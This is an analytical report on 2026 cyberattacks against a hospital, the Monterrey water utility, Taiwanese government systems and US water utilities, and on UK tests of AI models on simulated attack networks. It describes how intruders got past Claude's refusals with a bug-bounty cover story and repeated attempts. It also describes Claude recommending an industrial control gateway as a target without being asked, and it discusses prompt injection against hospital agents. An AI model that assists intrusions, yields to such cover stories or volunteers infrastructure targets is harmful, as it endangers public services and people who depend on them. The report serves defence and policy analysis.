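The University of New Mexico Health System runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, which treats the most serious injuries. At about 11 a.m. on October 26, 2026, its IT staff identified a threat on the network. Employees received phone alerts to turn off and unplug every desktop computer, according to local reports cited in Greig's *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (2026). The health system sent ambulances to other hospitals from 12:30 to 2:30 p.m. It also cancelled appointments at its 30-plus clinics, according to ABC News' *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026).

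The system handles about 100,000 emergency visits a year, or roughly 23 in an average two hours, so the diversion itself probably affected few people. But for those two hours, a badly injured patient had no top-level trauma centre anywhere in the state. Critical systems were working again by the following afternoon.

The extent of the intrusion is disputed. A new ransomware gang called BYOD claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines across the university and the hospital. The university says the attack affected some end-user devices but did not reach core systems or servers (Torpey, 2026, *Hacker Group Claims UNM Hospital Cyberattack, Then Apologizes and Offers Patients $2,500*). The university has not called the incident ransomware and denies making concessions to any group. The FBI is conducting a forensic analysis, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack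 diverts ambulances* (2026). Nobody has publicly shown that AI played a role.

If the University of New Mexico's account is right, much of the disruption came from its own decision to disconnect. Staff accepted an afternoon of disruption to avoid the risk of a much longer outage, and they could make that choice because someone had spotted the intrusion early. A ransomware attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center in the spring caused weeks of disruption. In the week before the New Mexico attack, hackers took down systems at University Hospitals in Cleveland, which had to work without critical ones through the weekend, according to Greig's follow-up, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*.

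BYOD apologised the next day, saying it had not known that the locked machines were helping to care for patients in real time. It offered the hospital free decryption keys but kept the stolen data. The gang may be lying, but if not, it attacked a trauma centre without realising it, and any reluctance it had to endanger patients came too late to help. An agent that picks victims by scanning the internet for weak points, as Claude Code did in 2025, could make such mistakes more common, because no person needs to look at a target before the attack starts.

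### The hospital's own agents

Hospitals are giving AI agents access to the records that extortionists want. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 28 percent said their organisations already had agents in regular use and another 44 percent said theirs were testing them. Asked about approval, 72 percent said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal permission from the IT department. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company that stands to gain from such worries, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

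An agent can leak records without any attacker. In 2024 an AI note-taker joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through an old recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

An outsider could also hijack an agent through prompt injection. The attacker would not need to steal a password, because the agent is already logged in. Depending on its permissions, the hijacked agent might look up sensitive records, change passwords or alter a doctor's orders. Experts told Bettelheim this was possible but gave no example from a hospital.

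Their advice is mostly about what a hospital should settle before an agent starts work. It should know which agents it has, decide what each may see and do, and monitor them. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and Imprivata executive, recommends credentials that limit an agent to one task for a specified time. Lewis (2026), in *AI is on both sides of the firewall*, also calls for strict authorisation.

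CISA and its partner agencies want human approval for high-impact actions. In a hospital, these would sensibly include changing a prescription or sending records outside the organisation. But nobody could approve every lookup on a busy ward, and a tired clinician may click "yes" without reading. Narrow credentials limit the damage in both cases, because a hijacked agent that can open one patient's chart for ten minutes cannot copy the whole database.

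## Intrusions run with AI agents: the Monterrey water utility and the energy companies

The intruder who broke into the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 wanted data, as did the extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025. In Monterrey, though, the AI model also found a possible route to the plant and recommended trying it, although nobody had asked it to look for one.

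### The evidence from Monterrey

The utility was one of about ten victims in a campaign against Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the campaign while testing new ways to observe hackers online. The intruder had left evidence, including long conversations with Claude, where outsiders could find it. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the intruder took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit released these findings alongside news of $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to make the campaign sound large. Of the bodies it named, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied one. The utility did not immediately comment.

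At Gambit's request, Dragos examined the intrusion at the utility and analysed more than 350 recovered artifacts, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. TrendAI's *Vibe Hacking* describes a server, run by the same intruder, that exposed conversations with the AI agent. These records are much stronger evidence of AI use than the odd programming style that suggested AI had written the wiper in Poland. They show less about what the intruder did without AI, and Gambit found that some of the victims had been hacked manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

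### From the office network to a login page

The intruder had Claude plan the intrusion and write, test and repair the tools, and had OpenAI's GPT models process the collected data and produce structured reports in Spanish. Claude's main program ran to 17,000 lines and used publicly known techniques. Another program went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that the AI did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

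Once inside the utility's office network, the intruder told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the plant and the office, and whose web page offered monitoring and control of industrial equipment. It identified the server as a gateway towards operational technology (OT) and recommended it as a priority target because of its link to critical infrastructure. Dragos says this took hours, and that a person working by hand would usually need considerably longer.

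A single password protected the page. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The intruder then went back to stealing data, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. SOCRadar lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bid records among the stolen data. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems or could see what the plant was doing.

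The attack failed at crossing from IT to OT, the third of the five steps from finding a target to causing an effect. Nobody knows what the intruder would have done with a working password. Gambit's strategy chief said the campaign was trying to get "every government identity they possibly could," which suggests little interest in the water equipment. But an intruder who was only curious could still have disrupted equipment by accident.

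The intruder probably had a chance to stop the login attempts. TrendAI, which studied the same campaign's attacks on six government bodies around the New Year, found that the intruder supervised the agent, and interrupted and corrected it when it went in an unwanted direction. If the same was true at the utility, a human on the loop saw Claude turn towards a water system and let it continue.

### Dragos's two conclusions

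Dragos concluded that the AI introduced no new industrial attack techniques. The methods were already public, and Dragos says it has not seen attackers use AI that can disrupt industrial sites on its own. It also concluded that the AI made OT visible to an attacker who had shown no meaningful knowledge of it. This matters because, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, far more attackers know how to break into IT than OT. A model that points out OT systems can make some of the attackers who only know IT a danger to infrastructure.

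Both conclusions can be true, because the first is reassuring about what one attacker can do and the second is a warning about how many might try. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, written for water utilities, similarly says that AI-enabled attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated but already make common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit.

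The second conclusion is based on one intrusion. A person without OT experience could perhaps have identified the server with a web search, but would first have had to notice it among the others. Claude supplied knowledge of a product, but the attack never got far enough to show whether Claude could work out how Monterrey's pumps and valves behaved. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, therefore went further than the evidence when he told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge."

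Dragos says that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities also need to detect intruders inside their OT networks. It sells products for this, including a platform for monitoring plants. At Monterrey, however, prevention worked, because the intruder could not get past the password. TrendAI also saw attackers fail at well-secured organisations where the agent could find no way further into the network. The best argument for more detection at Monterrey is the office network, where the intruder had enough time to explore, build tools and steal records.

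Dragos also claims more in its marketing than in its analysis. One page advertises the report as covering the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", although the intruder never got into that environment. The report's finding that AI added no new industrial technique is more credible, since a security company has little to gain from playing down a threat. But that finding reflects what Dragos had observed at the time, and it may soon be out of date. In August 2026, CISA warned of AI-generated code in attacks on industrial equipment, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*.

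### What Anthropic and OpenAI said and did

Claude resisted at first. The intruder claimed to be looking for security flaws under a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay people to find and report them. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude answered that legitimate bounty hunters document their actions and have no need to hide them. The intruder then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, and Claude went on to execute thousands of commands on government networks. TrendAI found that during the campaign Claude still often refused when a prompt named a government target, but that the intruder got past these refusals by trying repeatedly.

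Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It also said one of its newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that can disrupt misuse. OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and banned the accounts, and that its tools had refused to comply.

OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with the investigators' findings. Gambit says ChatGPT advised the intruder on how to move through networks and how likely they were to be detected, and Dragos found that GPT models processed data from the victims. Perhaps the models refused openly hostile requests but accepted others that resembled ordinary analysis.

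The bans probably came too late to affect the utility. The login attempts were part of an intrusion that began in January, and Gambit recovered its evidence in late February. In its statement, Anthropic describes responding to Gambit's claims and does not say it had detected the activity earlier.

Similar attacks continued after the bans. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated intrusions between April and June 2026 that affected a transport organisation, Mexican ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It reports data theft but no interference with the water supply. The attackers used commercial language models through an interface on their own server, which let them switch between models. Unit 42 discusses this activity together with the earlier Mexican campaign but does not say outright that the same people were responsible.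 Either the same attackers were soon using commercial models again after losing their accounts, or the bans had not stopped others from working in much the same way.

### The July 2026 campaign in Taiwan

On August 12, 2026, the Israeli security company Dream published research on an attack against an unnamed Asian government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the next day that it had been a target and that the attackers had used AI agents. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes in detail what Dream found in the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files.

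The attackers had combined two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. A framework is software that gives an AI model its tools, divides up the work and keeps track of results. The combined system ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. In twelve waves from July 1 to 4, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the agents took personnel records from the justice ministry.

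The agents found weaknesses such as predictable passwords and test features that developers had left accessible, according to TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan*. They did not need a previously unknown flaw. The agents also searched public sources for new techniques between waves and estimated which routes were most likely to succeed.

The agents also checked their own findings. They discarded seven false leads and treated a finding as confirmed only after six rounds of verification. The framework therefore did at least part of the checking that people had done in the 2025 espionage campaign, which gave the attackers one less reason to supervise closely.

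It is less clear what happened at the energy companies:

- SecureWorld says the agents scanned several of them, along with a nuclear safety agency, for the same kinds of weakness they had found in government systems.
- Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says the operation expanded to "reach" seven energy companies.
- SecurityBrief Asia says it "moved into" at least seven.
- A Chinese trade publication, in CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), goes furthest and says the attackers breached at least seven.

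All of these accounts appear to go back to Dream's research. SecureWorld gives the most specific account of what the agents did, and Al-Monitor also reports that they scanned the nuclear agency, so it is safest to say that the agents looked for ways into energy companies. Neither SecureWorld nor Tenable describes any contact with equipment that generates or distributes power. By that measure, the Monterrey intruder, who tried to log in to a gateway, got closer to a physical process.

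Nobody has established who was behind the campaign. Its internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and Dream considers this a clue. Tenable, another security company, notes that no second firm has confirmed a link to any Chinese state body. Tenable thinks the attacker was most likely a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, but it does not rule out a government operation or a deliberate false trail.

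### Who directed the work, and who could have cut it off

At Monterrey a person ran the campaign and used Claude as an assistant. In Taiwan the agents had more freedom but were not fully autonomous. The ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, and Tenable calls the attack "near-autonomous". Tenable quotes Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, as saying that people still chose the targets, set the goals, assembled the framework and reportedly persuaded the model that the attack was an authorised test.

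For infrastructure, the most important decision was to expand from government offices to energy companies. Tenable says the agents themselves chose when to move into new sectors. If so, they may have turned towards infrastructure without a specific instruction, as Claude did at Monterrey. But the operators may already have wanted access to energy companies, in which case the agents chose only the timing. If the framework had required human approval to expand, an operator who wanted only personnel records might have refused, but one who wanted access to the power sector would have agreed.

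Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off the Monterrey intruder because both hosted their models. They could have done so in January but apparently did not know about the intrusion then. In Taiwan, the frameworks were open-source, so nobody could withdraw them. A provider might still have been able to intervene, because an open-source framework can call a hosted model over the internet. If these frameworks did, the model's provider could have seen the requests and closed the account.

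Neither SecureWorld nor Tenable names the model behind the Taiwan campaign. SecureWorld reports that Dream argues more broadly that attackers can now build such systems entirely from free models and frameworks. If these attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no company could have monitored or stopped them. The model refused some attack steps at first, but its operators got past the refusals with the same kind of cover story the Monterrey intruder used. On a private machine, an attacker can keep trying to get past refusals without anyone seeing, whereas the provider of a hosted model could notice the repeated attempts.

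Taiwan's ministry says its monitoring units spotted unusual activity in July and issued advisories from July 20, sixteen days after the last documented wave. Earlier detection would have been difficult, because the agents' activity looked like a security scan in ordinary logs, and only the sequence of actions across several systems revealed the attack. A second login check would have been a simpler defence, since 84 of the 85 accounts the agents cracked also opened internal government systems without further proof of identity.

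## The summer 2026 attacks on US water systems and Siemens controllers

In late July 2026, intruders locked US water utilities out of the controllers at their pumps and tanks, and some utilities lost water pressure. The official alerts about those attacks do not mention AI. On August 19, five federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a different make of controller, but they reported no disruption. Some coverage has treated the two sets of attacks as one campaign, which makes it look as if AI has already stopped American pumps. The suggestion that AI played a part in the British generator shutdown that summer also relies on combining the two.

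### Thirty Minnesota systems, then a dozen states

The water plant in Braham, Minnesota, serves about 1,700 people. One Monday morning an operator found that its pump wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline, and the city drew on a storage tank and asked residents to use less water. According to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026), workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump.

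The Hacker News (2026) dates the attacks on Braham and more than 30 other Minnesota systems to July 26 and 27. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* puts Braham's outage on July 13. The earlier date may be a mistake, or the intruders may have tried their method there first. In Plymouth, two water towers and several sewage pumping stations had trouble with their cellular links, and staff ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated controls but kept the water running, though Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency.

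Other states soon reported similar trouble. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed overnight. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. CBS News later raised the count to at least a dozen states in *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

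In late August, CISA gave the first national count, reporting that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems in July. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) refers to utilities instead of systems. But one utility can have exposed controllers at several towers and pumping stations, so fewer than 100 utilities may have been involved. The attackers may also have failed to get into some of the systems they targeted.

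The attackers interfered with working equipment. In its July 30 alert, CISA (2026) said the activity had led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation, and the FBI and EPA had received reports of lost pressure and flooding. SecureWorld reports CISA's view that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, and infers that the attackers were mostly looking around and testing their access, which understates what happened. The damage was still small for a country with almost 50,000 community water systems, and eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* mentions no confirmed widespread contamination.

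### Why strangers could reach the controllers

A water tower or pumping station can be miles from the utility's office, and connecting its PLC to a cellular modem is a cheap way to monitor it remotely. If the modem has a public internet address and passes all traffic through, anyone on the internet can connect to the PLC. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers attacked in July had no firewall or gateway to screen those connections. McLaughlin reports that some devices still had their factory username and password.

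The owners did not always know about the connection. CISA warned that staff, vendors or the contractors who assemble control systems may have installed modems that are missing from inventories and that routine security scans don't detect. It therefore advised even utilities with good security to check for them. A contractor who sets up systems the same way in several towns can also repeat the same mistake in each. The FBI and EPA noticed such similarities among the victims, which would let an intruder reuse a successful attack elsewhere.

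The FBI and EPA suggest, among other remedies, putting controllers on a private mobile network that is closed to the public internet. This would keep out intruders who find targets by scanning the internet. But the attackers in Poland reached the smaller heat plant through a private mobile network, so a controller on such a network still needs a good password.

### What the intruders changed

Once connected, the intruders changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. This required little skill and no knowledge of the water system, but the operators' SCADA software could no longer reach the controllers at their old addresses, and engineers who drove out to repair them could not log in. At least one organisation also found altered programs in controllers at several sites. CISA told utilities to keep a clean backup of each controller's program and referred owners of one common model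 to the manufacturer's instructions for regaining access.

The effect depended on what each controller did. If a controller only reported a tank's level, the utility lost that reading. If it ran a pump, the pump might have stopped, or kept running when it should have stopped, which could explain some of the flooding. Lost pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. A boil-water notice is a precaution against this and doesn't show that the water was contaminated.

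Neither July 30 alert mentions AI, and the attacks they describe would not have required it. A person could have carried them out with a list of exposed controllers and the manufacturer's ordinary software.

### The suspected link to Iran

Suspicion quickly fell on Iran because the US government was already blaming an Iranian group for similar attacks. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies, describes a campaign that had disrupted controllers at water, energy and local government sites since at least March. The agencies thought the campaign was probably a response to Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel. They published the advisory in April and last updated it on July 22, four days before the Minnesota attacks, so it is not an official attribution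 of those attacks.

Some of the intruders' work in that earlier campaign took far more skill than changing passwords. They copied controllers' project files, which hold the program and settings for a particular site and so contain some of the plant-specific knowledge that attackers otherwise struggle to get. At one victim they loaded an altered program that kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without operators being warned. The agencies do not mention AI in their account of these intrusions.

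The evidence about the July attacks themselves was thinner:

- Minnesota officials had not identified the attackers by July 30, as Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported.
- A memo sent to members of the water industry mentioned Iran but offered no direct evidence tying it to the Minnesota attacks, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*.
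- US intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran was likely responsible, several officials told the press, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

On August 12, McLaughlin wrote that the government had not officially attributed the attacks and that no well-known Iranian hacking group had claimed them. An unnamed expert told her that intelligence connected the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Others soon attributed them to Iran without noting this uncertainty. On August 18, the think tank CSIS published *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), which drew on press reports and analysis by CSIS experts.

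In December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) identified CyberAv3ngers as the group behind the earlier attacks on US water utilities. US agencies tie this group to the Revolutionary Guard and to a 2023 campaign that compromised at least 75 devices, including ones at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The identification comes from a journalist rather than a government, in a story about a new campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which described the new campaign on November 30, found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. If that is right, the same attackers are now targeting equipment meant to limit harm when other systems fail.

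### AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

The August 19 warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026, AA26-231A), describes attackers searching the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. They use AI to write scripts for breaking into the controllers and disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing, and the targeted models include some safety controllers.

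The agencies call this reconnaissance and capability development, meaning that the attackers are studying their targets and refining their tools. They infer that the attackers are preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure later. Their account of how far the attackers have gone is slightly unclear. The agencies say the attackers are already changing data in controllers, perhaps as tests, but treat disruptive changes as a future step.

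The agencies do not report that any plant stopped or that any machine was damaged. In the advisory, they warn of consequences such as safety incidents and broken equipment only as possibilities. They name no attacker, victim or AI model, and do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated. Without knowing the model, an outsider can't tell whether a provider could have noticed the activity and blocked it.

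The attackers rely on known weaknesses, outdated software and default passwords. The consultancy 1898 & Co. points out that the advisory identifies no new vulnerability and describes a change in what attackers can do rather than a defect in a product. Siemens did not respond to the reporter's requests for comment (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools against industrial equipment. They give no measurements, but tests of AI agents on real controllers make the claim plausible. The scripts depend on a free software library that already handles communication with Siemens PLCs, so a competent programmer could have built something similar without AI. AI most helps people who couldn't have written the scripts themselves and those who need to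 revise them quickly when defenders respond.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that the activity was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects and that "the second half is cheap". He is right about crude effects, since an intruder who can write to a controller can often stop it or lock out its owner. Causing a particular kind of damage is harder because it also requires knowledge of the individual plant.

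The same attackers could be behind both events. The FBI had seen the July lock-outs only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, but the Iranian group named in April had also targeted Siemens devices. The agencies call the Siemens activity part of a wider threat to PLCs. However, several of the agencies that had blamed Iran in April did not name the August attackers. Even proof that one group was behind both events would not show that it had used AI in July.

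### The case for basic security

In July, CISA mainly advised utilities to disconnect controllers from the public internet, route any remote access through a gateway, change default passwords and accept connections only from known computers. A script has to reach a controller to attack it, whether a person or an AI wrote the script. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that "AI increases the urgency, but the vulnerabilities were already there."

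This argument is convincing for both of that summer's events. The July intruders came in through exposed controllers, and the August scripts need either an exposed controller or a poorly separated network. At Monterrey, a single good password stopped two rounds of AI-directed login attempts. Christopher Hills of the security company BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that changing default passwords takes discipline more than new spending.

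The rest of the work costs more. A utility that removes a modem must send someone to the tower or pay for a safer connection. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that manufacturers have to certify fixes for controllers, that installing one may require taking the plant offline, and that sometimes there is no fix. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has kept internet-connected technology out of his own system because he thinks securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

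Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, a company that sells network separation, argues that utilities will never install fixes fast enough to keep intruders out and should instead limit how far an intruder can go. Limiting an intruder's movement matters most against patient attackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that US officials have warned about for years. It hides inside infrastructure networks, perhaps to disrupt them during a war. Disconnecting a modem would have stopped many of the attacks in July and is a reasonable place for a small town to start, but it will not remove an intruder who is already inside.

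### Why US law does not require it

No federal rule requires water utilities to meet a minimum cybersecurity standard. Since 2018, community water systems serving more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, including those to computer systems, and prepare an emergency plan. They self-certify to the EPA that they have done so, and review the assessment and plan every five years. These steps are voluntary for smaller systems.

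According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), 81 percent of the nearly 49,500 community water systems, or about 40,000, serve 3,300 people or fewer. Together they supply only 7 percent of customers, roughly 23 million people. Focusing on large systems therefore makes sense for public health, but it leaves towns such as Braham outside the requirement.

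In 2024 the EPA said that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements. Its inspector general examined 1,062 systems that each served 50,000 or more people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which together served about 26.6 million users.

In March 2023, the EPA tried to go further by issuing a memorandum that told states to examine the security of operational technology (OT) during the inspections they already carry out at water systems every three years. Challengers sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the required rulemaking procedure and exceeded its powers under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Jerusalem Post reported that several states were among them. The EPA withdrew the memorandum that October. A new requirement would be much easier to defend in court if Congress wrote it into law.

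Congress has been slow to do so. Republicans and the water industry have long opposed federal standards, according to SEJ's *Cyberattacks On Water Utilities Renew Dem Calls For Regulations*. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had also created programmes for cybersecurity assistance and advanced-technology grants without specifying money for either, although it began funding resilience grants for larger systems in 2023.

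The federal government's immediate response to the summer attacks was mostly advice. The EPA held a public webinar, and on August 21 CISA published instructions for finding exposed equipment, which utilities were not required to follow. State officials told McLaughlin that the underfunded water sector lacked the resources and expertise to hunt for hackers on its own, and California's emergency office complained that cuts to federal cybersecurity staff had weakened the support it relied on.

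On August 7, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced a stronger measure, the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Under the bill, the EPA would set standards that vary with a system's size and risk, inspect a sample of systems each year and order corrections. States could take over enforcement if they had the capacity. State and locally owned systems, which are the vast majority, would lose their exemption from federal incident reporting.

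Senator Schiff's office's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026) lists $300 million for drinking water systems and the same amount for wastewater. Divided equally, the drinking water money would come to about $6,000 for each community system:

$300,000,000 ÷ 49,500 ≈ $6,060

That might pay for a gateway and some help installing it, but not for a security specialist. SecurityWeek describes the sums as annual, which would help more. The bill would only authorise the spending. Congress would still have to provide the money separately, which it has failed to do for some existing programmes.

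The American Water Works Association (AWWA), an industry group, instead supports an independent organisation that would write minimum requirements under EPA oversight. A similar body already writes standards for the electricity grid. Utilities would have more influence over the rules and might be more willing to accept them. But the grid's standards exist partly because a failure in one place can spread across several states, whereas an attack on a water system usually affects one community. The Congressional Research Service adds that a single community can still contain millions of people. It also warns that giving one overseer details of every utility's weaknesses could create a valuable target for hackers.

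A less contentious bill was already advancing before the Minnesota attacks. WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026) reports that a Senate committee had unanimously approved a water infrastructure bill by July 23. The bill would let existing grant programmes pay for cybersecurity and help utilities join WaterISAC, the sector's threat-sharing service, but it would not set minimum standards.

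Volunteers are filling some of the gap. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, helps run a project that sends security experts to rural utilities, and in August he and his partners announced a Water Watch Center to support more utilities. Braun told McLaughlin that philanthropy could not pay for this forever. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, doubted that another attack would be enough to change the politics, because officials would have to ask people already angry about prices to pay higher water and electricity bills.

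### What human control did in Minnesota

Operators limited the harm by running equipment themselves. In Braham, they restarted the flow by hand while the tank supplied the town, and Plymouth kept its towers and sewage stations working without automation. The FBI and EPA say the ability to switch to manual operation was one factor in how badly an attack affected a utility, and they advise utilities to practise it.

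This worked partly because water systems often give operators some time to respond. A full tank can supply a small town while someone drives to the pump. Manual operation also requires staff, and many utilities have few. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators, who could not staff every pump for weeks. And operators can only take over if they know something is wrong. The July intruders made this obvious by cutting off the controllers, but the earlier Iranian campaign disabled alarms and falsified what operators saw on their screens.

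A rule requiring human approval of AI actions would not have affected the July attacks, since no AI role has been shown and the attackers would not have obeyed it. It would not have constrained the attackers in the Siemens campaign either. They used AI to write their scripts beforehand, and the scripts could then run without the model. The AI provider could have intervened only while the attackers were using its model to write the scripts, when a request for a tool that reads data from a Siemens controller might have looked like ordinary engineering work.

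Utilities can already require human approval for changes to a controller. The FBI and EPA recommend setting its key switch to "run", which blocks unauthorised changes to its program and configuration. Where the switch is physical, an outside attacker with an AI agent and a stolen password still can't make those changes until someone at the plant turns the key.

Rules for AI could matter more when defenders use it. Braun's group is working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents that protect water systems from attackers in real time, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A utility could require an operator's consent before such an agent stopped a pump.

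## Tests of AI models against simulated industrial networks

US agencies warned in August 2026 that AI was making tools for industrial attacks much easier to produce, but they gave no measurements. Researchers can't let AI models attack a working power station, so they build simulated networks and record how far the models get. Scores rose very quickly during 2026, but the most impressive result comes from a simulated office network with no industrial equipment.

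### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks and defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built several. In the early ones, experts set up computers and services and planted a series of weaknesses leading to a final goal. An AI agent receives the goal and some software tools, then works without human help until it succeeds or reaches the token limit set by AISI. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI also counts the steps each agent completes, to distinguish agents that failed at once from those that nearly finished.

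Ranges are more demanding than capture-the-flag challenges, an older kind of test in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic model solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges in April 2026. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025. Yet the model finished AISI's simulated attack on a company in only 3 of 10 attempts. An agent with most of the necessary skills can still fail to complete an attack with dozens of steps.

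Ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI starts the agent with access to the network, so its tests don't cover choosing a victim or breaking into its network. Its early ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and they did not penalize an agent for actions that would have set off an alarm.

The missing penalty matters more as attacks get longer. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and each step carries a 2 percent risk that someone notices the intruder and shuts them out. The chance of finishing is then:

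0.98³² ≈ 0.52

If each step has a 5 percent risk of detection, the chance of completing all 32 steps undetected falls to 0.95³², or about 0.19. The 5 percent figure is hypothetical, and in practice some steps attract far more attention than others. But a test range without defenders has no risk of detection, so a careless agent can score as well as a stealthy one.

A simulated plant also behaves only as its designers programmed it. At a real plant, a valve may stick, or a maintenance crew may have disconnected a gate, as happened at the Bowman Avenue Dam.

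### AISI's results from April to December 2026

In early 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges (simulated networks) it had built, and none completed either. The first, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology (OT) but also has information technology (IT) sections. Zero Energy, a much better defended company network, followed later in the year. Like The Last Ones, it has no OT.

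| Reported | Range | Includes OT? | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | No | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | No | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | No | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
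| December | Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT sections, and AISI noted that this did not show the model to be bad at attacking OT.

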